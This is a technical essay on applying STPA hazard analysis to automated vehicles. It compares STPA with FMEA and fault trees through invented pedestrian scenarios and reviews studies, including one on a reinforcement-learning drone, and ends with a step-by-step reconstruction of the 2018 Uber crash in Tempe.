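The analyst then writes down the hazards and links each to its losses:

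- H1: The car is too close to a person or object to avoid it (L1, L2)
- H2: The car slows too sharply for the traffic behind it (L1, L2)
- H3: The car stands where it blocks the street (L1, L3)

H3 can lead to a death because there may be an ambulance behind the car. The analyst inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint, so H1 becomes "the car must always be able to avoid the people and objects near it". Another constraint can specify what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway.

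In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to list at most seven to ten hazards and to leave out components and causes. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) lists 176 hazards for a fully automated vehicle under development at Continental, a German automotive company. One is that the vehicle receives wrong data for its model of the surroundings. Under the later handbook's rules, this is a possible cause of a hazard, because wrong data matter only if the vehicle then does something dangerous. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists only six hazards for a motorway driving function, including that the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from other road users. A short list of vehicle-level hazards makes it easier to notice that something is missing.

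### The control structure

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a map of the system's feedback loops. Authority runs down the map and feedback runs up. The lines represent information and need not correspond to wires, so they can include a manager's instructions as well as signals to a valve. A line for a command shows only that there is a way to send it. In later steps, the analyst examines whether the command arrives and whether anyone obeys it.

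The driverless car's control structure might contain five controllers. The fallback layer, a separate program with its own radar, brakes if the planner does not deal with an obstacle.

| Controller | Commands | What it needs to know | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | Streets and hours of service; instructions to remote staff | Whether the cars and staff can cope with those streets | Records of hard braking; staff reports |
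| Remote staff | Answers to the car's questions; ride settings | What is around the car | Camera images; the car's speed |
| Planner | Path, speed and strength of braking | Where the person is and will go; how hard the brakes will respond | Perception's reports and forecasts; nothing on how hard the brakes will respond |
| Fallback layer | Full braking | Whether someone is in the lane; whether the planner is dealing with it | Its own radar; a signal that the planner is braking |
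| Brake controller | Force on the brakes | What the planner and fallback layer have ordered; whether the wheels are skidding | Their orders; wheel speed |

Leveson and Thomas derive the last two columns from each controller's responsibilities. In their aircraft example, a unit that must pulse the brakes in a skid needs wheel speeds to detect the skid. The same reasoning exposes a gap in the driverless car. The planner is responsible for stopping in time, but it cannot judge this without information about how hard the brakes will respond, which nothing provides. Drawing the map can reveal such a flaw before the analyst considers any accidents.

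The map also shows the planner and the fallback layer commanding the same brakes in parallel. Either can act without waiting for the other, but Leveson and Thomas warn that this arrangement can spread responsibility too thinly and leave each controller acting on assumptions about what the other will do.

Commands are not always easy to tell from feedback. When a remote worker tells the car that the lane ahead is open, the car may treat the message as advice and decide for itself. Leveson and Thomas base the distinction on authority and goals. A controller makes decisions to achieve a goal and supervises whatever is below it, whereas feedback may come from something with no such responsibility. Misclassifying a message has little effect on the analysis. If the analyst treats a command as feedback, the third step will not cover it, but the fourth step considers missing, late and wrong feedback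 and should lead to the same accident.

Real control structures can have more parts. Thomas drew one for a test car that ran Baidu's Apollo 2.0 driving software but was built by another manufacturer. It includes a pilot and a copilot as safety drivers, a monitoring program, an emergency stop and the screen through which the crew and the software communicate.

The level of detail in the control structure limits what an analyst can find. Kou and colleagues note that conventional STPA represents an end-to-end driver as a single controller, which leaves out the interactions inside it. They divide the learned system into its internal modules and extend the control structure to include its development. If the training scenarios omit weaving traffic at motorway junctions, the analysis can then treat including it as a control action that the development team failed to provide. For the mid-block crossing,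 an analyst could likewise add the people who choose the training data and consider what happens if they include only marked crossings.

### Unsafe control actions

The third step goes through the commands one at a time. An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. A command can be unsafe in four ways: nobody gives it when the situation requires it, somebody gives it when it is dangerous, it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long. For the command "brake", the analysis of the mid-block crossing could include these entries:

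| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | U1: The planner does not order braking when a person is in the lane ahead | H1 |
| Not given | U2: The fallback layer does not order full braking when a person is in the lane and nothing less will stop the car in time | H1 |
| Given | U3: The planner orders full braking when the lane is clear and another vehicle is close behind | H2 |
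| Given | U4: The planner orders too little braking to stop short of a person who stays in the lane | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | U5: The planner orders full braking more than 1.2 seconds after a person steps into the lane 40 metres ahead | H1 |
| Wrong duration | U6: The planner stops braking before the person has left the lane | H1 |
| Wrong duration | U7: The planner keeps the car stationary in the lane after the person has left | H3 |

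The car needs 21.75 of the 40 metres to stop once the planner has given the order. It covers the other 18.25 metres in about 1.2 seconds, which is the figure in U5. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" for such figures, since engineers often do not have them at an early stage.

Each entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context matters most because braking is safe in some situations and unsafe in others. Engineers would not build a command into the car if it were always unsafe. The context must describe the actual situation, not the controller's estimate of it. "The planner stops braking because it has lost track of the person" would be a mistake in this table, because losing track is only one possible cause of U6 and the analyst could then overlook others.

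An analyst shouldn't drop U1 just because the fallback layer would brake instead. In STPA, analysts consider the worst case, in which the safeguard might not work or might not suit the situation. Leveson and Thomas add that designers would want to prevent the planner's error even if the safeguard were perfect. The same four types apply to people. For example, a remote staff member could tell the car to move on while somebody is still in front of it.

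Engineers invert each entry to get a constraint on a controller. For example, U6 becomes "the planner must not stop braking until the person has left the lane". They can use these constraints as software requirements and test cases.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe control action as provably complete, reasoning that a controller either gives a command or does not, and that a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. This rules out a fifth type, but the analyst's table may still omit a context in which braking is dangerous, and the control structure may omit a command.

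### Two accidents without a failure

The fourth step of STPA is to find loss scenarios, which describe how an unsafe control action could come about or how a correct command could fail to have its effect. A controller may issue an unsafe command because it has broken down, its rules are wrong, another controller has given it a bad command, or its process model is false. If the process model is false, the analyst has to explain why. For instance, feedback may have been wrong, late or absent, or the controller may have misread it.

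#### A pedestrian who turns back

In U2, the fallback layer does not brake although only full braking would stop the car in time. One possible cause is a rule that the fallback layer does not act whenever the planner signals that it is already braking. Without this rule, the fallback layer would often brake hard for people who are about to leave the lane, and a vehicle behind might hit the car.

Suppose a woman steps into the lane 40 metres ahead of an automated car. The perception system predicts that she will be out of the lane in 2.5 seconds. The planner commands gentle braking of 2 m/s², which would bring the car to her crossing point after about 3.5 seconds, one second after she is predicted to have left. After 2 seconds, she drops her phone and turns back for it.

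At 2.2 seconds the car is 11.8 metres from her and moving at 10.6 metres per second. Full braking would still stop it in 11.5 metres. The fallback layer's radar detects her, but the planner is signalling that it is braking, so the fallback layer stands down. Tracking's specification allows 0.8 seconds to revise a forecast when somebody changes direction, and the planner has another 0.2 seconds to order full braking. The planner gives the order at 3 seconds and the brakes respond at 3.2, when the car is about 2 metres from her. It hits her at about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h.

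Every component met its specification. The fallback layer wrongly treated the planner as handling the woman, because the signal it received showed only whether the planner was braking, not how hard. The planner's team could assume that the fallback layer would cover the second the planner takes to revise a plan, while the fallback layer's team could assume that a braking planner has the situation under control.

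The scenario leads to a constraint on the interface between the planner and the fallback layer. The planner's signal must include the deceleration it has ordered, and the fallback layer may leave the braking to the planner only if that deceleration would stop the car before it reaches anyone in the lane. At 2.2 seconds, the planner's gentle braking would need 28 metres to stop the car, so the fallback layer would take over and stop it less than half a metre from the woman.

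This constraint would also make the fallback layer brake hard when the pedestrian walks on, which is the nuisance the original rule was meant to prevent. The designers could reduce the nuisance by making the planner brake at 3 m/s² from the start, which would stop the car in 37.5 metres, so the fallback layer would not need to act. The car would then slow down more than it needs to for most pedestrians. STPA shows that the two rules have to fit together, but the designers still have to choose between comfort, traffic flow and safety margin.

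#### A gentle ride

In the other scenario, the planner gives the right command but the car does not carry it out. Suppose the company offers a gentle ride for passengers who use wheelchairs. When a passenger asks for it, the remote staff select a setting that limits braking to 2 m/s² so that the wheelchair does not tip. The brake controller applies this limit to every command it receives, as its specification requires.

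A few streets later, a man steps into the lane 40 metres ahead and stops. With the same 0.7-second total delay as in the earlier example, the car has 29.5 metres left when the brakes respond. It could stop in that distance at 6 m/s², but at 2 m/s² it hits him at about 10 metres per second, or 37 km/h. The fallback layer can't help, because its commands pass through the same brake controller, where the ride setting limits them too.

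Leveson and Thomas give an aircraft version, in which the brakes do not respond to an automatic command because someone has earlier switched the braking system to another mode. The car's control structure already showed the gap, since the planner received no information about how hard the brakes would respond. The scenario turns this gap into a constraint that the brake controller must send the planner and the fallback layer the strongest deceleration it will deliver whenever that limit changes. With this information, the planner could keep to 11 metres per second (40 km/h), a speed from which the car could stop in 38 metres even with gentle braking.

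Exempting emergency orders from the limit would also protect the man in the road, but it might injure the passenger. Injury to either person falls under L1. Since the remote staff and the planner each act correctly on the information available to them, the company has to settle the conflict in advance, in the design or in its rules for the service.

An analyst could easily miss this scenario. To find it, they must include the ride setting among the variables in the planner's process model, and Abdulkhaleq and colleagues found no guidance on how to choose these variables. They used the driving situations that car makers already list for another kind of analysis, such as motorway, car park and junction. A list of road types would help an analyst consider a person who crosses mid-block, but it would not lead them to a wheelchair setting.

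Leveson and Thomas say that the most common mistake in this step is to list single factors, such as "delayed feedback" or "loss of power", instead of writing down whole scenarios, because a list hides how the factors combine. In the gentle ride example, no single factor looks like a fault. Vague constraints are another weakness. One from the Continental project requires the vehicle to receive correct data all the time while driving. This describes what the designers want, but it doesn't specify what to do when the data are wrong.

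### The same crossing in an FMEA and a fault tree

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with the parts. The engineer takes each one, lists how it can fail, and traces the effect forward to the whole car. For the mid-block crossing, the result might look like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect on the car | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera | Sends no image | Perception may miss the person | Second camera, lidar |
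| Planner's computer | Crashes | No braking order from the planner | Fallback layer |
| Fallback radar | Reports an empty lane | No backup if the planner also fails | Self-test |
| Brake controller | Delivers less force than ordered | Car needs more distance to stop | Second brake circuit |
| Radio link | Drops out | Remote staff cannot answer the car | Car stops and waits |

These are real dangers, and the table would help engineers guard against them. For hardware with a known failure rate, they can also estimate how often the failure in each row will occur. An STPA of the same car should also include such failures, since a broken actuator is one reason a braking command might have no effect.

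The pedestrian who turns back would not appear in this table, because nothing in that scenario fails. The row on the brake controller partly covers the gentle ride, since the car brakes less than the planner ordered, and an engineer who asked for every reason the force might be low could arrive at the ride setting. But the brake controller is meeting its specification, so an engineer who defines failure as a departure from specification would look for leaks and worn pads. The usual remedy, a second brake circuit, would be subject to the same limit.

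Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to its causes, so Kou and colleagues classify it as deductive and FMEA as inductive. An engineer might put "the car does not brake for a person" at the top of the tree, with two branches below it, "the planner does not order braking" and "the fallback layer does not order braking". An AND joins the branches because both must be true for the top event to happen. If each happens once in 1,000 encounters and the two are independent, the top event happens once in a million encounters.

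The stand-down rule makes this figure wrong, because under that rule the planner's gentle braking keeps the fallback layer passive. An engineer who already knew this could correct the tree by adding a branch, but Thomas objects that nothing in the underlying model prompts the engineer to do so. The model's events are departures from specified behaviour, which are either true or false and lead in one direction from cause to effect. Gentle braking is a matter of degree, and the stand-down rule is specified behaviour, so neither fits the model. The one-way chain also leaves out the possibility that the woman turned back for her phone because she saw the car slowing down.

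The car industry's main standard on electronic faults, ISO 26262, has a similar boundary. As Abdulkhaleq and colleagues quote it, a hazard is a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of the system. They conclude that the standard excludes hazards that arise without a malfunction. Its wording is slightly wider, because it counts unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent" as a malfunction. Nobody intended the gentle ride to weaken an emergency stop, so on a generous reading that scenario could be included if the design intent is that of the whole car, but not if it is that of the brake controller alone, because the limit worked as intended. Kou and colleagues note that a companion standard, ISO 21448, extends the analysis to hazards that come from limited performance or misuse and involve no fault.

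ISO 26262 provides a way to rate risks, which STPA lacks. Engineers grade each dangerous event by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily somebody could avert it. They then assign one of four levels, A to D, which set how strict the safety measures must be. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues gave every event in their driverless vehicle the worst grade for avoidability, since no driver would be expected to take over. They regard the two methods as complementary, and used the results of STPA's first step in the standard's rating process before returning to STPA to identify unsafe control actions.

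Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results of an STPA by the losses they lead to, but that would rank the two scenarios at the mid-block crossing equally, since both lead to L1. To decide which to fix first, the company would have to estimate how often pedestrians turn back in front of its cars and how often passengers ask for a gentle ride.

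## How well STPA works, and what it cannot show

The two scenarios at the mid-block crossing are invented. They show how STPA works, but not whether engineers find more hazards with it than with an FMEA or a fault tree. Finding out requires applying several methods to the same design and comparing the results, preferably against an accident the analysts do not know about.

### Comparisons with older methods

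Leveson makes the strongest claim for STPA in her opening chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013), where she writes that the causes it identifies are a superset of those that other techniques identify. She appeals to experimental comparisons, industry projects, and the theoretical argument that STAMP treats chains of failures as a special case. The theoretical argument shows that an analyst can describe a failed radar in an STPA, but not that the analyst will think of it. STPA has no step that takes the engineer through every part in turn, as an FMEA does.

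The Electric Power Research Institute ran a blind study on a nuclear plant's high-pressure coolant injection system, which pumps water into a reactor that is losing coolant. *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides by Thomas, describes the study as a test of which methods could identify the accident, but does not give the result. Blinding prevents hindsight from guiding the analysts, and the result is easy to score because a method either identifies the accident or does not. But even a clear success would cover only one accident in one system, and the same method could still miss others.

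EPRI had a practical reason to compare methods. EPRI's Ray Torok told advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that engineers at power companies found traditional failure analysis less effective than they wanted for digital controls (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, 2013). He added that software with faults can be safe if the plant manages those faults at a higher level.

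EPRI favoured combining methods. Its *Digital Systems Engineering Framework* describes STPA as effective at identifying unsafe control actions in digital systems, and fault tree analysis as effective at identifying random hardware failures and how much each one matters. EPRI then built HAZCADS, which uses both. A later NRC meeting summary, which covers EPRI's work on six approaches, records that no single method was sufficient. The four main approaches were event trees, STPA and two kinds of FMEA, one of which traces effects back to causes.

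These conclusions are hard to reconcile with Leveson's superset claim, at least as a description of what analysts achieve in practice, but they support the narrower claim that STPA finds hazards that failure-based methods miss. John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook, was one of EPRI's four representatives at the 2013 meeting, so EPRI was not wholly independent of the method's advocates.

For automated driving, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, report a very large advantage for a method that combines STPA with the risk rating from ISO 26262 and a state machine. A state machine lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it between them, and they added one because neither of the other methods represents how a hazard turns into a loss. They used the combined method to generate 1,880 simulations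 of a car meeting an obstacle at a T-junction, varying the car's speed, the time to impact and the grip of the road. Steering manoeuvres avoided 81% of the collisions, and the mean impact speed fell to 9.0 km/h, from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone.

Those results measure how well the manoeuvre works. For the analysis, Arab and colleagues claim that their combined method covers 100% of hazards, unsafe control actions and test conditions, against at most 1% for traditional methods. They did this counting themselves, on their own method. Nobody can count the hazards an analysis has missed, so 100% can only refer to the hazards on their list and the range of conditions they chose. They acknowledge elsewhere that engineers cannot identify every hazardous state in advance. The study supports using STPA to generate tests systematically, but it did not have separate teams analyse the same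 car with different methods.

### Probabilities

STPA gives no probabilities, which is a common objection to it. Leveson replies that the older methods take their probabilities from hardware, which wears out and breaks at random. Software does the same thing every time it receives the same inputs, so a failure rate for it has no clear meaning.

This is a good reason not to invent a failure rate for the planner, but numbers are still needed because the situations that expose a wrong requirement occur with some frequency. In the fault tree for the mid-block crossing, the chance that neither the planner nor the fallback layer brakes was one in a million encounters. In a fleet that meets a million pedestrians a day, that is one dangerous encounter a day. If one pedestrian in 100,000 turns back at the wrong moment, the stand-down rule would produce ten more dangerous encounters a day, none of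 which would be in the fault tree. An STPA can identify the missing scenario, and observing pedestrians can show how often it occurs. HAZCADS divides the work in a similar way.

### Completeness and the analyst

STPA also has no test for whether the team has found everything, and its results depend on who does the analysis. Thomas acknowledges in his slides that analysts have traditionally applied the method without systematic procedures. He proposes having software list the contexts to consider for a command. The analyst names the variables in the controller's process model and the values each can take, and the software generates every combination. The analyst then marks the combinations in which giving the command, or not giving it, would be hazardous.

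Thomas applies this to a valve that can shut off the main steam line of a nuclear plant. Three of the variables record whether a particular pipe or tube has ruptured, and the fourth records whether the other cooling systems are adequate. Each variable has two values, so there are 16 contexts. The software reports a conflict in the seven contexts where something has ruptured and the other cooling is inadequate. Leaving the valve open may spread contamination, but closing it cuts off the only cooling that still works. Thomas suggests it may be best to leave the valve open until the operators find a solution. The same check on the driverless car would show that when a person is in the lane and another vehicle is close behind, full braking and not braking are both hazardous.

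With the tables, analysts cannot forget a combination of the listed variables. But the software cannot add a variable that nobody has entered, such as the ride setting, so a table can include every combination and still omit the wheelchair scenario. Simplifying a table can also drop cases. In Thomas's example of a train door controller, the process model allows for the train's motion or position to be unknown, but his summary table for the "open door" command includes only known values. Unknown values matter for a driverless car, which will often be unsure what is in front of it.

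Engineers could estimate how many scenarios they have missed with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams analyse the same car separately. One finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so its 50 are probably about half of the total, which would then be near 100. Together the teams have found 70, so about 30 remain. The estimate assumes that the teams' oversights are independent. Teams with the same training and drawings will tend to miss the same scenarios, which makes the true number higher than the estimate.

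### Hundreds of requirements

A thorough STPA can produce so many requirements that they are hard to manage. Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*, write that an STPA of something as complex as automated vehicles and their surroundings can yield up to a few thousand. Working with the UK Civil Aviation Authority, they analysed the operation of electric aircraft that take off vertically. They obtained 432 requirements, although at that stage they had covered only unsafe control actions in the two highest of five priority classes. Merging duplicates reduced the total to 202.

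To rank the requirements, Chen and colleagues asked experts to score each one on four factors. The type of remedy counts for 40% of the score, and removing a cause by design scores higher than adding a warning or training. Whether existing regulations already cover the requirement counts for 30%, and the time and cost of meeting it count for 15% each. The researchers combined this score with the priority of the unsafe control action. They then tested the ranking by varying the experts' scores by up to 10% in many simulations. Some requirements barely moved in the ranking, but others shifted by more than five places.

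The simulations show how sensitive the ranking is to small differences of opinion, not whether the experts were right. The ranking also doesn't provide the missing probabilities. One factor is called likelihood, but it has only two values, and a cause counts as likely when no existing rule covers it. Cheap and quick remedies score higher, so the ranking is a reasonable guide to what to do first but a poor guide to what a company can leave undone, since an expensive requirement may be the only protection against a fatal accident. Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on this one case and do not claim that it works everywhere.

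FMEA can also produce long documents. Torok told the NRC's advisers that an FMEA of every part might run to 1,000 pages, while one focused by a top-down analysis might need only 100, though both figures were guesses. Much of an FMEA covers failures that do not affect safety. An STPA starts from losses, so each of its requirements is at least linked to a hazard.

### Controllers whose rules nobody can read

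An analyst using STPA explains an unsafe command by examining the controller's beliefs and decision rules. This is difficult when the controller is a neural network, because its rules are spread across many numerical weights that people cannot read as instructions. Much of the analysis still applies to a vehicle with a learned planner. For example, the gentle-ride limit would be just as dangerous, because it is in the brake controller. But when the learned planner itself stops braking too soon, the analyst can seldom say why.

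*UniSTPA*, the motorway study by Kou and colleagues, deals with this by dividing an end-to-end driver into its internal modules. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) instead divide the task into phases. Their method is for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. They keep STPA's first step, identifying losses and hazards, but use the phases in place of the control structure. They train the program on the whole task but test it on each phase separately, adding disturbances such as sensor noise, slow motors and wind to look for conditions associated with unsafe behaviour. Based on the results, they limit where the program may operate and change its training, then repeat the process.

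Senczyszyn and colleagues tried this on a simulated delivery drone that has to fly through a forest and land. The flight had three phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing), and the published results cover obstacle avoidance. The drone got past a single tree in every flight without wind, in 95% of flights in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, in 55% at 9 and in 40% at 18. With three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90% of flights. They attributed the failures mainly to avoiding action of the wrong strength. They planned further training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but do not report whether these changes worked.

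In calm air, where its success rate was 100%, the drone also came closer to the single tree than the permitted minimum of 0.25 metres. The study defined this as a hazard, so starting with hazards had a real benefit here, because a test that recorded only completed flights would have missed it.

Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with winds up to 4.5 metres per second. That is too generous, because one flight in 20 failed at that wind speed and the drone broke the separation rule even without wind. The samples were also small. Twenty successes in 20 flights are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

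Testing each phase separately also brings back the problem of composition. The obstacle test always started the drone at a fixed distance from the tree. If the navigation phase sometimes ends with the drone closer to the tree or moving faster than in that test, good results in both phases do not show that the whole flight is safe. The analyst would have to show that each phase ends in a state covered by the next phase's tests, which is the same condition that contracts between components must meet.

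The analysis of commands also becomes less informative. In an ordinary STPA, an unsafe control action refers to a specific command, as in "the planner stops braking before the person has left the lane". One of the drone's unsafe control actions is that the program fails to provide obstacle avoidance when the drone approaches an obstacle, which comes close to restating the hazard. Senczyszyn and colleagues accept that their method can find correlations between conditions and failures but gives limited insight into causes, that testing may miss rare cases, and that a simulation may leave out real-world hazards. Their method is better described as hazard-led testing than as a way to interpret a learned controller.

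### What an STPA adds to a safety argument

An STPA gives a safety argument a list of hazards and a list of constraints, and records how they are connected. An NRC document suggests that the method could streamline the regulator's reviews of digital controls because it ties the analysis closely to the regulations. For the driverless car, an engineer could trace the constraint on when the fallback layer may stand down back to the hazard of getting too close to a person.

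The analysis gives no evidence that the car obeys the constraint. To get that evidence, engineers need to inspect the fallback layer's software and test it together with the planner and the brakes. They can also check some constraints while the car is driving. Schubert and colleagues cite work by Gautham and others that uses STPA loss scenarios to design runtime monitors. Monitors and overrides are especially useful around a learned planner, whose behaviour engineers can sample but not fully inspect. These safeguards protect only against dangers that somebody has identified, so their value depends on the quality of the hazard list.

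A safety argument therefore needs separate support for the claim that the car meets its constraints and the claim that the list of constraints is adequate. Tests and inspections can support the first claim, and an STPA can support the second. The STPA is more convincing if several people with different backgrounds took part and if the team checked the list against accidents and near misses that it had not used to draw it up. If a car in service brakes late for a reason missing from the analysis, the company has to reopen the analysis, even if the car met every constraint on the list.

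## The 2018 Uber crash, step by step

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's experimental ADS was driving a Volvo XC90 along Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when the car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The fullest account is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The road was dry and the street lighting was on. The car was travelling at about 72 km/h, the speed limit, with an operator in the driver's seat whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The nearest crosswalk was 116 metres further along the road from where the woman was crossing.

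The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away, and the ADS tracked her from then on. The NTSB used Uber's data to reconstruct what the software did:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stays where it is | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is | None |
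| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying put and moving along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer past on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Steering plan no longer works; suppresses braking for one second |
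| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The car hit her at about 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed slightly before the alert, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS planned to pass the object on the right. The woman was walking from the car's left to its right, so the plan would have taken the car toward the side she was heading for. Even at 1.2 seconds, the ADS had probably not detected that anything was crossing. It normally predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and by then she was in the car's lane.

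### How the forecast went wrong

The ADS predicted an object's path from its label and its tracking history, the record of its earlier positions. Each label usually came with a goal, such as following the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, explains that when the label changed, the ADS no longer used the object's tracking history.

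A single position gives no speed or direction, so after most changes of label the ADS predicted that the object would stay still. If the label did not change before the next reading, the ADS combined a history of only a fraction of a second with the assumption that the object would follow the lane. The forecast therefore switched between an object standing in the next lane and one moving along it, neither of which would enter the car's path.

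The NTSB does not say why Uber designed the software to discard an object's earlier positions when its label changed. One possible reason is that a new label can mean the sensors have picked up a different object, which would make the old positions misleading. Driving software that does not label objects would not have this fault, though it might have an equivalent one that is harder to see.

The ADS assigned no goal to objects it labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and did not count them as possible obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. This works for a cardboard box, but an unknown object may be a person. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second crosses one of Mill Avenue's 4-metre lanes in about three seconds, during which the car travels 60 metres.

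Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The ADS could still use their observed speed to predict that they would cross, but only while it labelled them "pedestrian", and it never gave the woman that label. The NTSB gives two explanations for this that are not quite consistent. One passage attributes the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk, because the design did not account for people who cross elsewhere. Another says that the system could identify pedestrians in such places but would not expect them to cross, and attributes the missing label to the difficulty of recognising objects. The classifier (the software that assigns labels) worked as Uber designed it according to the first explanation, but made a mistake according to the second.

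Keeping the history might not have been enough. Several seconds of it would have shown an object moving steadily sideways, but the ADS also considered the goal associated with the object's label, and the NTSB does not describe how the system weighed the two.

### Braking in an emergency

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³ (a rate called jerk). It then began "action suppression", holding back its planned braking for one second while the ADS checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take control. The operator got no alert when the pause began. Uber told the NTSB that it introduced suppression because false alarms might cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

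If the danger remained after one second, the ADS braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, even if braking harder would have made the crash less severe.

Together, these rules left almost no role for automatic emergency braking. A situation counted as an emergency only if the limits were already too low to prevent a collision. After another second at the same speed, the car would need to brake even harder. Unless the obstacle moved away or the car found a way around it, the ADS would never brake hard in an emergency, and only the operator could.

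The following calculations use the NTSB's recorded speeds and times but are not the NTSB's own. They assume that the brakes respond immediately and that the woman is at the point of impact when the car arrives.

At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact, travelling at 19.9 metres per second. At the ADS's jerk limit of 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach its deceleration limit of 7 m/s². In that time the car covers 25.6 metres and slows to 15 metres per second. It needs another 16.2 metres to stop, or about 42 metres in all. With a correct forecast, the ADS could therefore have stopped 8 metres short of her without exceeding either limit, and suppression would not have applied. This remained possible until about 2.2 seconds before impact.

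At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was 22.3 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. To stop in that distance, it needed to brake at 19.3²/(2 × 22.3), or about 8.4 m/s². This exceeded Uber's limit, but the police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. The next table compares ways of braking from that moment.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Calculated result |
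|---|---|
| 9 m/s² at once | Stops about 1.5 metres short |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | Hits her at 37 km/h |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | Hits her at 56 km/h |
| No hard braking, as happened | Hits her at 63 km/h |

If Uber had removed the suppression and let the ADS brake to soften a crash, but had kept both limits, the impact would have been only 7 km/h slower. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the braking would still have been building up when the car reached the pedestrian. The wrong forecast contributed more to the crash than the suppression did, because it delayed braking until ordinary braking was no longer enough.

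### The Volvo's own emergency braking

The XC90 came from the factory with a system that detects pedestrians and cyclists, warns the driver and brakes if the driver does not respond. This system was off whenever Uber's ADS was in control. According to the NTSB, both companies considered the two systems incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no rule for which system took priority if both sent braking commands.

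Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because it slowed enough for her to get past. In the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

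These results are probably somewhat optimistic. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. In the three collisions, the car would have had to slow by more than 50 km/h, whereas the NTSB gives 45 to 48 km/h as the most the system could reduce the car's speed when it detected a pedestrian or cyclist. But physical tests support the general finding. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across the road. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

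Uber broke no federal rule by switching off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, because US safety standards did not require it. The modified car still complied with every standard it had met before, but in some respects it was worse at avoiding a collision than an unmodified one.

### The operator as a component

In its safety concept, Uber treated the operator as a component with a written specification. She had to monitor the road and the ADS, keep her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, take over in an emergency, and record unusual events on a tablet. A company rule banned using hand-held phones while driving.

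She broke these rules. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but its data showed she had not touched it.

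The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the crash site, and nothing blocked the view. Full braking begun within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. That estimate is cautious, since the car was still 37 metres away at the end of those 1.9 seconds and could stop in about 22 metres.

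The specification required the operator to supervise an automated system, which people do badly. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people monitor such a system less well when it rarely fails, an effect known as automation complacency. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the ADS in control, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Uneventful trips gave her little reason to expect that she would have to intervene on the next one.

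The operator's reliability therefore depended on the software's. If engineers halved the number of software errors, the operator would see fewer errors, pay less attention and miss a larger share of those that remained, so the number of dangerous errors would fall by less than half. A fault tree that multiplied the software's failure rate by a fixed failure rate for the operator would leave out this effect.

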